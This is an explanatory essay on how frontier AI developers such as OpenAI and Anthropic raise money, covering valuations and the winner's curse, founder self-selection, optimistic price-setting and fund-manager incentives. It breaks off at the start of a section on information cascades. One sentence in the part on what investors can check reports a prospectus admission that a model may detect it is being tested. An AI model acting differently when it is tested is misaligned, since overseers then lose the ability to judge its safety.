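# Investor incentives and overoptimism in the funding of frontier AI developers

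## How frontier AI developers raise money, and what investors can check

Frontier AI developers are companies that train, or raise money to train, AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their main expense is computing, and they sign contracts for it years ahead. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases came to about $900 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue does not yet cover costs this large, so developers sell shares. In the first half of 2026, US companies raised $372 billion in venture deals of $100 million or more, according to Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026). About two thirds of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and a newer company, Prometheus.

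Investors can inspect only part of what they buy, because the rest depends on future events. Some developers tell them that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is a few years away, and that the developer will be able to keep it under control. Nobody can verify either claim yet. If investors pay for such claims, competition for their money may favour the developers that promise the most. It may not, because investors know they are hearing a sales pitch, and because AI has advanced fast enough that some forecasts that looked extravagant have held up.

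### How a funding round works

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. To raise money, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors of its choosing in a "round", usually named by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). One or more lead investors settle the price and terms, and others join. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller fraction of the company.

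Venture funds, such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, pool other people's money to buy into young companies, but frontier AI developers now need more than these funds alone can supply. The investors Anthropic (2025) named in its $13 billion round included the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar, a Canadian teachers' pension plan, and asset managers such as BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, which invest on behalf of savers. Technology companies often put in the most. The largest investors in the $122 billion round that OpenAI (2026) closed in March were Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing or chips to OpenAI. Another $3 billion came from individuals, through their banks.

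The pre-money valuation is the value that buyer and seller put on the company before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation is that value plus the cash. In February 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, Nairametrics reported. By the end of March it had commitments of $122 billion, which brought the post-money valuation it announced to $852 billion. The new investors' share is the cash divided by the post-money valuation, which is about 14% here.

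Press reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, which matters when comparing rounds. Comparing one round's post-money valuation with the next round's pre-money valuation shows how existing shareholders have fared. In November 2026 OpenAI closed the first part of another round at $1.25 trillion, having sought $1.4 trillion before AI shares fell that autumn, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The Paypers, citing CNBC, describes the $1.25 trillion as pre-money, which makes the gain since March about 47%.

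The main funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic are listed below. Some of the figures are estimates from *OpenAI IPO* and *Anthropic stock* by Forge, a marketplace for private shares that works from companies' certificates of incorporation. The figures for OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 rounds are those the company announced, as reported in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The last two Anthropic entries come from the company's own announcement (Anthropic, 2026) and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

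| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2019 | $194 million | $1.9 billion post-money | Forge |
| OpenAI | April 2023 | $150 million | $28 billion post-money | Forge |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | The Energy Mag |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion post-money | The Energy Mag |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion committed | $852 billion post-money | OpenAI |
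| OpenAI | November 2026 | about $11 billion, first part of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion pre-money | Hindustan Times, The Paypers |
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $125 million | $0.6 billion post-money | Forge |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $446 million | $4.6 billion post-money | Forge |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $4.5 billion | $61.5 billion post-money | Forge |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion post-money | Anthropic |
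| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion post-money | Forge |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion post-money | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | November 2026 (stock market listing) | more than $100 billion | about $1.5 trillion post-money | WGCU |

Announced funding totals can include money that is conditional, due later or promised earlier. Of OpenAI's $122 billion, $35 billion from Amazon depended on conditions such as a stock market listing before the end of 2028, and Nvidia and SoftBank each owed two later payments of $10 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). That leaves at most $47 billion payable at the close. Anthropic's $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, as Quartz (2026) noted. Some valuations come from deals that bring the company no money. Fortune (2025) reported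 in August that current and former OpenAI employees planned to sell about $6 billion of their own shares at a valuation of $500 billion, while the round then raising money for the company valued it at $300 billion.

A company's valuation can grow faster than the value of an investor's stake. Between March 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold. Its share price, adjusted for a later split, rose by a factor of 10.5, from $5.61 to $58.90, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The valuation rose more than the share price because Anthropic issued new shares.

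### Why a headline valuation can overstate a company's worth

A post-money valuation is the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares. This gives the company's value if all shares have the same rights. In private companies they usually don't, because new investors ask for protections that founders and employees lack.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company, which gives it a headline valuation of $1 billion. If the company is sold, the investor can either take the $100 million back before anyone else receives anything or take a tenth of the proceeds. The company is equally likely to sell for $1.2 billion or $80 million. The investor would receive $120 million from the larger sale and the whole $80 million from the smaller one, an average of $100 million, which is the price paid. But the average value of the whole company is only $640 million,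 so the headline valuation overstates it by 56% without anyone having lied or overpaid.

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured this effect for 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and priced each class separately. Reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion at fair value.

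Gornall and Strebulaev's leading example, from an earlier version of their paper (2017), is the payments company Square. In October 2014 Square sold shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by its 388 million total shares gives a reported valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public, ahead of all other shareholders. Gornall and Strebulaev put the company's fair value at $2.2 billion. A year later Square listed at $9 a share, and the protected investors received extra shares to make up the difference. A reported valuation can also rise while a company loses value. When the rocket company SpaceX raised money in 2008 after failed launches, its reported valuation rose 36%, while its fair value, on their model, fell 67%.

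This evidence does not justify cutting the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic by 48%. Forge lists plain terms for both, under which investors can claim their money back once and all rounds rank equally. Its summary has no entry for guarantees at a listing, like the one Square gave. With plain terms, the overstatement depends on how likely the company is to be sold at a low price. If the chance of the good outcome in the example above rises to nine in ten and the investor's price remains fair, the overstatement shrinks to about 8%. In November 2026, buyers of ordinary Anthropic shares paid $83 each, more than investors had paid for protected shares in May.

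Investors in Anthropic's $65 billion May round did not all pay the same price per share. According to Forge's figures, they spent $59.5 billion on about 101 million shares (counted before the split) at the full price, and the remaining $5.5 billion on about 163 million shares at less than a tenth of that price. The buyers of the cheaper shares had probably secured the right to a fixed price in earlier deals. The $965 billion valuation applies the full price to every share.

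### What investors can check

Revenue and use are the easiest things to check. A prospective investor can ask for accounts, bank statements and customer contracts, and a company that falsifies them commits fraud. Outsiders have to wait longer. In May 2026 Anthropic announced "run-rate" revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, of more than $47 billion. In August, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reported figures in line with that. The autumn prospectus, the document a company must publish before listing, gave second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion. Four such quarters make $46.4 billion, close enough to the May figure to support it.

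Companies still have some discretion in how they define revenue. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer points out that Anthropic's run-rate figure includes sales to customers who break its usage policy and are later cut off. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke the policy supplied 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. The lawyer also found that the prospectus omits a claim in its first confidential draft about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The lawyer attributes the deletion to pressure from the staff of the US securities regulator, who do not review private rounds in this way.

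Investors can largely check the performance of a released model, because anyone with an account can give it and a rival model the same tasks. Testing does not establish how well a good score on a published test predicts useful work, or whether the developer trained the model on similar questions.

Investors see only what a developer chooses to show them of its unreleased models and training methods. Companies that supply the computing know roughly how much of it a developer uses, but not how well the developer uses it. Some claims about unreleased work can be checked only in part. For example, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that its own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. An auditor could count the contributions, but it would be harder to determine whether they speed up research by a comparable amount, which matters more to anyone betting on the next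 model.

Investors cannot check when AGI will arrive or whether systems that do not yet exist will be safe. They can ask for a developer's reasoning and judge its quality, but there is no record to inspect and no test to run. Safety is difficult to establish even for present models. Anthropic admitted a "significant limitation" in its assessments in a draft of its prospectus, because a model may detect that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Investors could at least check how much a developer spends on safety research, but Anthropic left that figure out of the filing, though it had published the share of its research computing that went to safety in one sample week. A developer could also spend heavily on safety research and still fail to make its systems safe.

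A high valuation does not by itself show that investors are paying for claims they cannot check. In March 2026 OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, which put its post-money valuation at about 35 times annualized revenue. Anthropic's in May was about 20 times. Investors who pay such multiples are betting on growth. But Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and an investor who ignored every statement about AGI could have paid a high price based on that record. Investors in neolabs, young research companies that raise large sums before they have a product, have no such record to examine.

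### Overoptimism, exaggeration and bets that fail

Someone making a claim about the future is overoptimistic if they believe it is more likely to come true than the available evidence supports, and is exaggerating if they say it is more likely than they believe.

Three hypothetical founders are each raising money for an AI system meant to do all of a company's bookkeeping by the end of 2028. Based on the evidence, each has a 30% chance of succeeding. Each founder's company would be worth $10 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so its expected value is $3 billion.

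- The overoptimistic founder has fallen for her team's early results. She sincerely puts the chance at 70% and tells investors so.
- The exaggerating founder writes "maybe 30%" to his co-founder and tells investors 70%.
- The founder making a reasonable bet believes 30%, says 30%, and sells shares at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

Investors who accept the 70% will pay up to $7 billion for a company worth $3 billion. Suppose that none of the systems can do the job by the end of 2028. All the investors lose their money, and the three companies look the same from outside. Yet the third founder's investors made a good purchase that happened to fail, as most venture investments do. Rothschild & Co describes data on 230,000 investments, about three quarters of which lost money. If all three systems had worked, as could happen with a 30% chance of success, the first founder would still have been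 overoptimistic and the second would still have misled his investors.

Outcomes give investors some evidence of whether founders overstate their odds. Suppose that half of the founders who announce a 70% chance of success really have one, and the other half have only a 30% chance. If one of these founders fails, the probability that the founder overstated the odds rises from 50% to 70%. If the founder succeeds, it falls to 30%. Outcomes from several founders provide stronger evidence. If ten founders each announce 70% and only three succeed, then either they were overstating their odds or they had bad luck that would occur only about once in a hundred tries if the odds were accurate.

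That last calculation treats the ten results as independent, but forecasts of AGI are far from independent. Ten developers who all expect AGI by the same year are relying on much the same trends in computing and research, so one surprise can make them all right or all wrong. Investors can get better evidence of overoptimism by comparing a developer's claim with what forecasters with nothing to sell expected that month, and by checking which facts known at the time the developer failed to consider. To detect exaggeration, they need to find out what the developer said in private.

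## Why competition for capital can favour the most optimistic developer

Investors can put too much money into an overoptimistic developer even if nobody lies to them. When they choose among several developers, they hear a range of estimates, and the most attractive is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers' estimates of their own prospects differ.
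2. Part of the difference is error.
3. Capital goes to the developers that promise most.
4. Investors do not fully correct for the error.

If all four hold, the developers that raise the money are more optimistic, relative to their actual prospects, than developers in general. Their estimates could still be close to the truth if developers as a group are too cautious.

### Five honest founders

Suppose five founders each have a project worth $10 billion, but none of them knows it. Each founder makes an estimate that is correct on average. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of $3 billion, so about two thirds of estimates fall between $7 billion and $13 billion. An investor backs the founder with the highest estimate.

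The highest of five such estimates is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the true value, according to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*. Here that is $10 billion + 1.163 × $3 billion, or about $13.5 billion. An investor who buys a tenth of the company at that valuation pays $1.35 billion for a stake worth $1 billion.

The gap grows with the number of founders. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate it for *n* founders by the point on the standard bell curve that has a fraction 0.5264^(1/*n*) of the area below it. For twenty founders, that fraction is 0.968 and the point is about 1.86 standard deviations above the average.

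| Founders competing | Average of the highest estimate | Excess over true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 billion | 0% |
| 2 | $11.7 billion | 17% |
| 5 | $13.5 billion | 35% |
| 10 | $14.6 billion | 46% |
| 20 | $15.6 billion | 56% |

Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. The bidder who values an uncertain thing most highly tends to have overestimated it. An early paper on it, by Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971), examined oil companies bidding for drilling rights. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, describes the same problem for anyone who ranks options by estimated value and picks the top one, even without rival bidders.

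The effect does not depend on a normal distribution or on equally good projects. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Here, "the favourite" means the project with the highest estimate, and "the best" means the project with the highest true value.

- The favourite's estimate minus the favourite's true value is at least as large as the favourite's estimate minus the best project's true value, because no project is worth more than the best.
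- That second difference is at least as large as the best project's estimate minus its true value, because no estimate is higher than the favourite's.
- If each estimate is right on average, the last difference averages zero. The favourite's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the winner's curse depends on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good projects whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Suppose each project is worth $10 billion and each estimate is off by $3 billion. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher of the two averages $11.5 billion. If the errors always go in the same direction, the higher estimate is $13 billion half the time and $7 billion the other half, so it averages the true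 value of $10 billion and the winner's curse disappears.

Frontier AI developers rely on much the same trends, so they probably share many of their errors. If shared assumptions accounted for three quarters of the variance in the five founders' errors, the highest estimate would average $11.7 billion instead of $13.5 billion. But shared errors can make all five estimates too high at once, and an investor won't notice this by comparing the founders with one another. The winner's curse is therefore a better explanation of why the best-funded developer is more optimistic than its rivals than of why a whole industry expects AGI soon.

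Shared errors can also lower estimates. If a shared error had lowered all five founders' estimates by $3.5 billion, the highest estimate would be almost exactly right on average, and an investor who marked it down would be making a mistake.

### When some developers really are better

So far all the projects have had the same true value, which is the worst case for an investor because choosing well gains them nothing. The winner's curse weakens as the differences between the projects' true values grow. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* replaced some faulty simulation figures but kept this conclusion.

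Let true values vary as well, following a bell curve around an average of $10 billion. A founder's estimate is now the sum of the project's true value and an error. A high estimate is partly a sign of a good project and partly a sign of a large error, in proportion to how much each of them varies:

share of the leader's margin that is error = error variance ÷ (error variance + quality variance)

The margin is the amount by which the leader's estimate exceeds the average, and variance is the standard deviation squared. The results below are again for five founders and an error of $3 billion.

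| Standard deviation of true values | Leader's estimate, on average | Leader's true value, on average | Share of margin that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $13.5 billion | $10.0 billion | 100% |
| $1 billion | $13.7 billion | $10.4 billion | 90% |
| $3 billion | $14.9 billion | $12.5 billion | 50% |
| $6 billion | $17.8 billion | $16.2 billion | 20% |

Rational investors can use this formula to correct the estimates they hear. If quality and error vary equally, they halve the gap between each founder's estimate and the average. Smith and Winkler showed that investors who make the right correction are not disappointed on average. But when all estimates are equally reliable, the correction leaves the founders in the same order, so rational investors still back the most optimistic one, though they pay less than they would without the correction. They are right to do so, because that founder's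 project has the highest expected quality of the five.

The ranking of founders' claims can change after investors discount them if some founders are more reliable than others. Suppose companies' true values average $10 billion and typically vary by $3 billion. One founder, whose errors are typically $3 billion, claims $14 billion. A more careful founder, whose errors are typically $1 billion, claims $13 billion. Investors should halve the first claim's margin above the average, giving $12 billion, but cut the second's by only a tenth, giving $12.7 billion, so the second company has the higher estimated value despite the lower claim.

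Investors who skip this step favour careless founders, even if careless founders are no more optimistic on average. Suppose ten projects are each worth $10 billion. Five founders misjudge the value of their projects by about $1 billion, and the other five by about $5 billion. One of the careless five will have the highest estimate more than nine times out of ten.

To make the correction, investors need to know how much quality varies and how large the errors usually are. Ben-Haim asks where these numbers would come from. An investor in restaurants could compare earlier restaurants' results with their business plans. AGI has no comparable record, because no company has yet built it and seen what it earned. An investor can correct a developer's revenue forecast with far more confidence than its forecast of AGI.

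### How much of the difference is error

Startup competitions give some idea of how much informed people disagree about the same company. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) examines 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. Judges of the same startup had the same application materials, and each scored it alone. Even so, 62% of the variation in scores came from disagreement about the same startup, and 38% came from differences between startups' average scores.

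Part of that 38% is also luck, because each average comes from about eight scores and would vary somewhat even if all the startups were equally good. After allowing for this, about 70% of the variance in a single judge's score is specific to that judge. If the judges' common view is correct and everything else is error, about 70% of the margin of a startup chosen on one judge's score is error. Averaging five judges' scores would cut that share to about a third.

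This rough estimate could be wrong in either direction, because the judges may all share a mistake or a dissenting judge may have noticed something the others missed. Gius also did not observe what the founders believed. But the winner's curse applies to investors' judgements as much as to founders' claims, and on this evidence one expert's enthusiasm is a poor guide to a company's value.

Some startups really are more promising than others. Howell (2016), in *Learning and Success in Entrepreneurship*, found that across nearly 100 competitions, judges' rankings predicted a startup's later outside financing and number of employees, whether or not it won.

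### Founders select themselves

Optimists are more likely to start companies, so founders tend to be optimistic even before investors choose among them. Imagine 100 researchers, each considering leaving a well-paid job to pursue an idea with a 20% chance of success. Their estimates of that chance are normally distributed around 20%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and leaving seems worthwhile only to those who put it at 30% or more. About 16 of them leave, and on average they believe they have a 35% chance.

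The economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar found signs of such a filter among French businesses, as Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* describes. They used a survey covering about 23,000 firms, whose entrepreneurs had started out in 1994 or 1998, and compared the growth the entrepreneurs expected with the growth recorded in tax accounts. Founders of new businesses were more overoptimistic than people who had taken over a family business. Landier's explanation is that founders go into a business because the idea excites them, whereas heirs do not choose theirs.

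Overoptimism also rose with education and career experience. Landier and Thesmar suggest that people with excellent jobs need stronger hopes to give them up, which would apply to a senior AI researcher who leaves a large company to found a new one. But entrepreneurs with expertise in their industry were more realistic than others, and such a researcher has that expertise too. The French data do not show which effect is stronger among founders of AI companies, and few of the businesses in the data can have resembled a frontier AI developer.

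Founders who started out with high expectations still had them three years later, so an investor cannot count on early experience to lower a founder's estimates.

Landier and Thesmar found that optimistic entrepreneurs preferred to use their own and their families' money because they thought investors undervalued their ideas. In many industries, the most optimistic founders may therefore sell fewer shares to outside investors than realistic ones do. Frontier AI developers can rarely fund themselves this way, because almost no founder can pay for the computing.

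### Whether money follows the boldest claims

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in the 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that predictions of early AGI attract funding. Taylor argued that this pushes people towards making such predictions, whether or not they are aware of it. As evidence that the pressure had large effects, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, within about ten years. The survey is evidence of what executives believed, but it does not establish that their beliefs brought in money or were wrong.

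The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, for roughly the reasons Taylor gave, but disputed much of the rest. Most people Alexander knew with short AGI timelines worked at nonprofits, which do not sell shares. Alexander also objected to calling sincere but biased reasoning a "scam", and thought one could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure towards long timelines. Alexander thought a better test would be to survey AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. Taylor replied that writing an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias would have required lying.

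Another commenter described an opposite bias. According to the commenter, many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and feared another. They regarded long timelines as respectable and associated short ones with hype. If the commenter was right, concern about funding was making some researchers more cautious.

Pressure to play AGI down can coexist with pressure to play it up, because the first acts on professors whose grants depend on the field's reputation and the second on founders who need billions of dollars this year. The selection argument requires only that the people who raise the most money are mainly the more optimistic ones. Taylor's essay makes that plausible, but testing it would require comparing how much bold and cautious developers raised.

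Some forecasts that sounded like hype in 2019 have also proved accurate. Six years after the essay appeared, one commenter admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that most others underrated it. When someone profits from a claim, the evidence for it deserves closer scrutiny, but the claim may still be true.

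Investors can also split their money among several developers. If they split it equally between the two founders with the highest estimates in the first example, the average estimate they rely on is $12.5 billion instead of $13.5 billion. With the top three, the average is $11.7 billion, and with all five it is $10 billion, so the effect of choosing among them disappears. The real market is somewhere in between, because several developers have raised large sums but a few companies take most of the money. Spreading money across developers also doesn't remove the optimism that led their founders to start them.

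Concern for reputation restrains short-term forecasts more than long-term ones. Anthropic sold shares three times in 2026, and a company that raises money that often may have to face the same investors within months of missing a sales forecast. A developer that forecasts AGI in five years can raise many rounds before investors can tell whether it was right. Reputation also deters deliberate exaggeration more than sincere overoptimism, because founders who believe their own forecasts expect to be proved right and so see no risk to their reputation.

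### Optimistic investors set the price

Investors also disagree with one another. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when they do, the share price at any moment reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority, who are the ones trading the shares (as summarized in Bart and Masse, *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, 1981).

Suppose ten investors can each put $1 billion into a developer. The least enthusiastic thinks the company is worth $10 billion, the next $12 billion, and so on up to $28 billion. Their average valuation is $19 billion. If the developer needs $3 billion, it has to persuade only the top three, who value it at $28 billion, $26 billion and $24 billion, so it can sell shares at a valuation of $24 billion. The other seven investors think this is too high, but they can only decline to invest.

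In a stock market, pessimists can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. Their sales add to the supply of shares and push the price down. Private companies' shares are very hard to borrow, so pessimists have almost no way to bet against a private developer. There may be few trades of any kind between funding rounds, and investors who have lost faith in a company do not affect its valuation until it next tries to raise money.

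The effect depends on how much money the developer needs. If the developer in the example needed $8 billion, it would have to persuade eight of the ten investors, including one who values it at $14 billion. It could then sell shares at a valuation of no more than $14 billion, well below the investors' average estimate. Miller's argument therefore applies best to a young company that needs only a few optimistic investors. A developer that wants $100 billion has to persuade many more people, including some who are doubtful, unless its most optimistic backers are extremely rich.

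Optimistic investors can also take into account that others declined to invest. An investor who knows that seven others have declined to pay $24 billion has reason to wonder what they noticed, and may lower the bid. Miller's effect is strongest when investors do not make this inference or cannot find out who declined.

Research on listed companies gives mixed support to Miller's argument. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports robust evidence that shares are overvalued when investors disagree about them and also find them hard to sell short. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports that shares on which analysts disagreed more went on to earn higher returns. Miller's theory predicts lower returns, because optimists would have bid those shares up too far. Private developers meet both of the conditions in the first paper, but neither paper studied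 private companies.

In Miller's model, investors pay no more than they think a company is worth. Some real investors may pay more, because they expect to gain even if the developer's claims are false.

### Learning only from projects that went ahead

*Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) explains why investors can fail to learn from experience that they should discount high estimates. In the paper's model, investors do not know how to translate their impression of a project into an expected return. They look up earlier projects that gave them the same impression, but they can find only those that somebody funded. They then work out what those projects earned on average, and invest if the average exceeds the cost.

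In Jehiel's main example, with dollar figures added, half of all projects are lucrative and return $100 million, and the other half are poor and return nothing. Every project costs $60 million. An investor's impression of a lucrative project is either "good" or "medium", with equal probability, and the impression of a poor project is either "bad" or "medium". Investors form their impressions independently because they look at different features of the project.

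A project that looks medium has an even chance of being lucrative, so it returns $50 million on average. Investors who know how impressions relate to returns will turn it down and fund only projects that look good to them, all of which are lucrative.

A newcomer then studies the projects that these careful investors funded. The newcomer's impressions differ from theirs, so half of these projects look medium to the newcomer, and every one of those made $100 million. The newcomer concludes that medium projects are excellent and starts to fund them, losing an average of $10 million on each.

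The error shrinks but persists once many investors copy the newcomer and some of their projects fail. Suppose everyone now funds the projects that look good or medium to them. All the lucrative projects go ahead, but only half of the poor ones do, because the other half look bad to whoever is considering them. Two thirds of the funded projects that look medium to any given investor are therefore lucrative. Their average return appears to be about $67 million, still above the $60 million cost, so investors keep funding medium projects at a loss. If the cost were $70 million, investors would fund three quarters of the medium projects. The apparent return would then equal the cost, while the true return would still be $50 million.

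Skilled investors make this error worse for everyone else, because the more selective they are, the better the record of funded projects looks. A newcomer to venture capital who studies the best firms' successes may conclude that wild ideas usually pay off, without seeing the wild ideas those firms rejected.

The bias disappears if all investors form the same impression of each project. An investor looking back at projects that seemed medium then sees only those that seemed medium to their backers too, so the returns are a fair sample. Investors in frontier AI should therefore be less prone to this error when they rely on published test results, which everyone can see, than on a private meeting with a founder.

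The model assumes that investors do not adjust for the missing projects. Jehiel cites experiments in which people neglected such gaps when the gaps were not obvious or were hard to adjust for. The model also assumes that investors can see how funded projects turned out. Most investments in frontier AI are too recent for their outcomes to be known, so the model applies more to the habits investors bring from earlier technology companies than to what they have learned from AI developers.

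### When disagreement is a good sign

Gius's data from startup competitions suggest that investors would miss some of the best investments if they avoided companies that only a few people believe in, for fear that those few are overestimating them. Among startups with the same average score, those on which the judges disagreed more did better later. A 20% increase in disagreement was associated with a third more funding, a 2% higher chance of a sale or stock market listing (as forecast by the data company PitchBook), and a 2.5% higher chance of reaching $1 million in yearly revenue. These startups were no more likely to fail, so the judges had not simply been disagreeing about riskier companies.

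Gius's explanation is that the valuable ideas are those that a few people believe in and most do not, because an idea everyone likes attracts imitators and one everyone dislikes attracts no money. The leading example is Airbnb, which the investor Fred Wilson turned down because he could not imagine air mattresses on living room floors replacing hotel rooms. Paul Graham, founder of the startup programme Y Combinator, was enthusiastic.

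On this account, investors are sometimes right to trust the most optimistic judge. But the study was correlational, and about half of its sample came from a single competition in Arizona. It also measured disagreement among outside judges, so a founder whom every outsider considered deluded would score low, however optimistic the founder was.

Gius also compared startups by how distinctive their descriptions were. Among the less distinctive half, disagreement between judges was not significantly linked to revenue or to the chance of a sale or listing, but startups that divided the judges still raised more money than those that did not. Gius suggests this may be because many venture funds let one enthusiastic partner approve an early investment. Such a fund in effect acts on the highest of its partners' estimates. This helps it find companies like Airbnb, but also leads it to back ordinary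 companies that one partner has overrated.

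## Why investors may back claims they do not believe

An investor can think a developer's central claim is probably false and still have good reason to buy its shares. Investors can therefore fund the developers with the boldest plans even if none of them has suffered the winner's curse.

### Long odds and large prizes

Suppose an investor can buy a stake for $1 billion in a developer that says it will build AGI within five years. The investor sees a 3% chance that the developer succeeds and the stake becomes worth $50 billion, and a 97% chance that the stake becomes worthless. The expected value of the stake is 0.03 × $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion price, so the investor buys it despite believing that the developer is almost certainly wrong.

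The purchase makes sense if the probability of AGI is above 2%. But investors have no good way to tell a 3% chance from a 1% chance, and at 1% the $1 billion stake is worth only half its price. An investor who believes the chance is 3% when it is actually 1% would lose $500 million on average.

Lopsided payoffs also favour ambitious founders over reliable ones. Another founder, with a bookkeeping product, might offer the same investor a $1 billion stake that has a 30% chance of becoming worth $4 billion. That stake is worth $1.2 billion on average, less than the one in the AGI developer, even though the bookkeeping founder is ten times as likely to succeed.

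This reasoning works best for young companies. Buyers in Anthropic's stock market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A fiftyfold gain would take it to $75 trillion, more than twice the yearly output of the US economy. Anyone buying at $1.5 trillion must expect a decent chance of a more modest success. That success need not involve AGI, because selling enough coding tools could also justify the price.

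### Fund managers share gains but not losses

Managers of venture funds typically keep 20% of any profit. If the fund loses money, its clients bear the loss.

If the same $1 billion stake had only a 1% chance of becoming worth $50 billion and were otherwise worthless, it would lose $500 million on average. If it were the fund's only investment and it succeeded, the profit would be $49 billion and the manager's 20% share would be $9.8 billion. A 1% chance of receiving that share is worth $98 million to the manager. After paying the manager, the clients would lose $598 million on average.

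The manager may even prefer this bet to a sound one. A $1 billion stake certain to grow to $1.4 billion would earn the manager $80 million and the clients $320 million. On average, the long shot would earn the manager $18 million more than that and leave the clients $918 million worse off.

The temptation weakens when a fund holds other profitable investments and calculates the manager's share on its total profit. Suppose the fund also has a certain profit of $1 billion from another company, which would pay the manager $200 million. If the fund adds the long shot, there is a 99% chance that the loss wipes out this profit and the manager gets nothing, and a 1% chance that the fund makes $50 billion and the manager gets $10 billion. Adding the long shot therefore reduces the manager's average share from $200 million to $100 million.

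Managers with no other profits to lose therefore have the most to gain from long shots. They include managers of vehicles that hold a single company, which investors do use to buy into frontier AI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a fund that holds about 18% of its assets in Anthropic through a special-purpose vehicle. It also describes other funds built to hold shares in companies before they list. Not all of these pay their managers a share of profits.

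Clients can refuse to invest in a manager's next fund, but it may take many years to learn whether a bet on AGI has succeeded. In the meantime, the manager can point to paper gains whenever a developer sells new shares at a higher price. Managers' incentives cannot explain all the money in frontier AI, because technology companies invest their own money and bear any loss in full.

### Selling to the next investor

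An investor may also knowingly overpay, hoping to sell to someone who will pay more. Wang and Chen (2026) review the theory in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. They split a price into a part that expected future cash flows justify and a "bubble" part that depends on resale. In the simplest version, the bubble part must grow on average at the rate of return investors require.

Suppose a developer's prospects justify a valuation of $10 billion, but its shares sell at a valuation of $15 billion. Investors require a return of 10% a year, and each year there is a 20% chance that the extra $5 billion vanishes. If the extra value survives the year, it must have grown to $5 billion × 1.1 ÷ 0.8, or about $6.9 billion, to give investors their required return and compensate them for that risk. Investors who know the shares are overpriced and may fall can then still buy them and earn a fair return on average.

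Buying shares without believing the developer's claims is riskier for private investors than for stock market traders, because private investors often have to wait for a listing or a company-approved sale before they can sell. It would have worked well with Anthropic, whose share price rose almost fifteenfold between March 2025 and the listing, a gain that buyers made whether or not they believed statements about AGI. That gain does not prove that there was a bubble, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of the market, and they list highly valued private AI developers among the parts with bubble-like features.

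### When investors copy each other

Investors who know little about a developer may rely on the judgement of its existing backers. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of how such copying can become an "information cascade", in which people sensibly ignore their own information.

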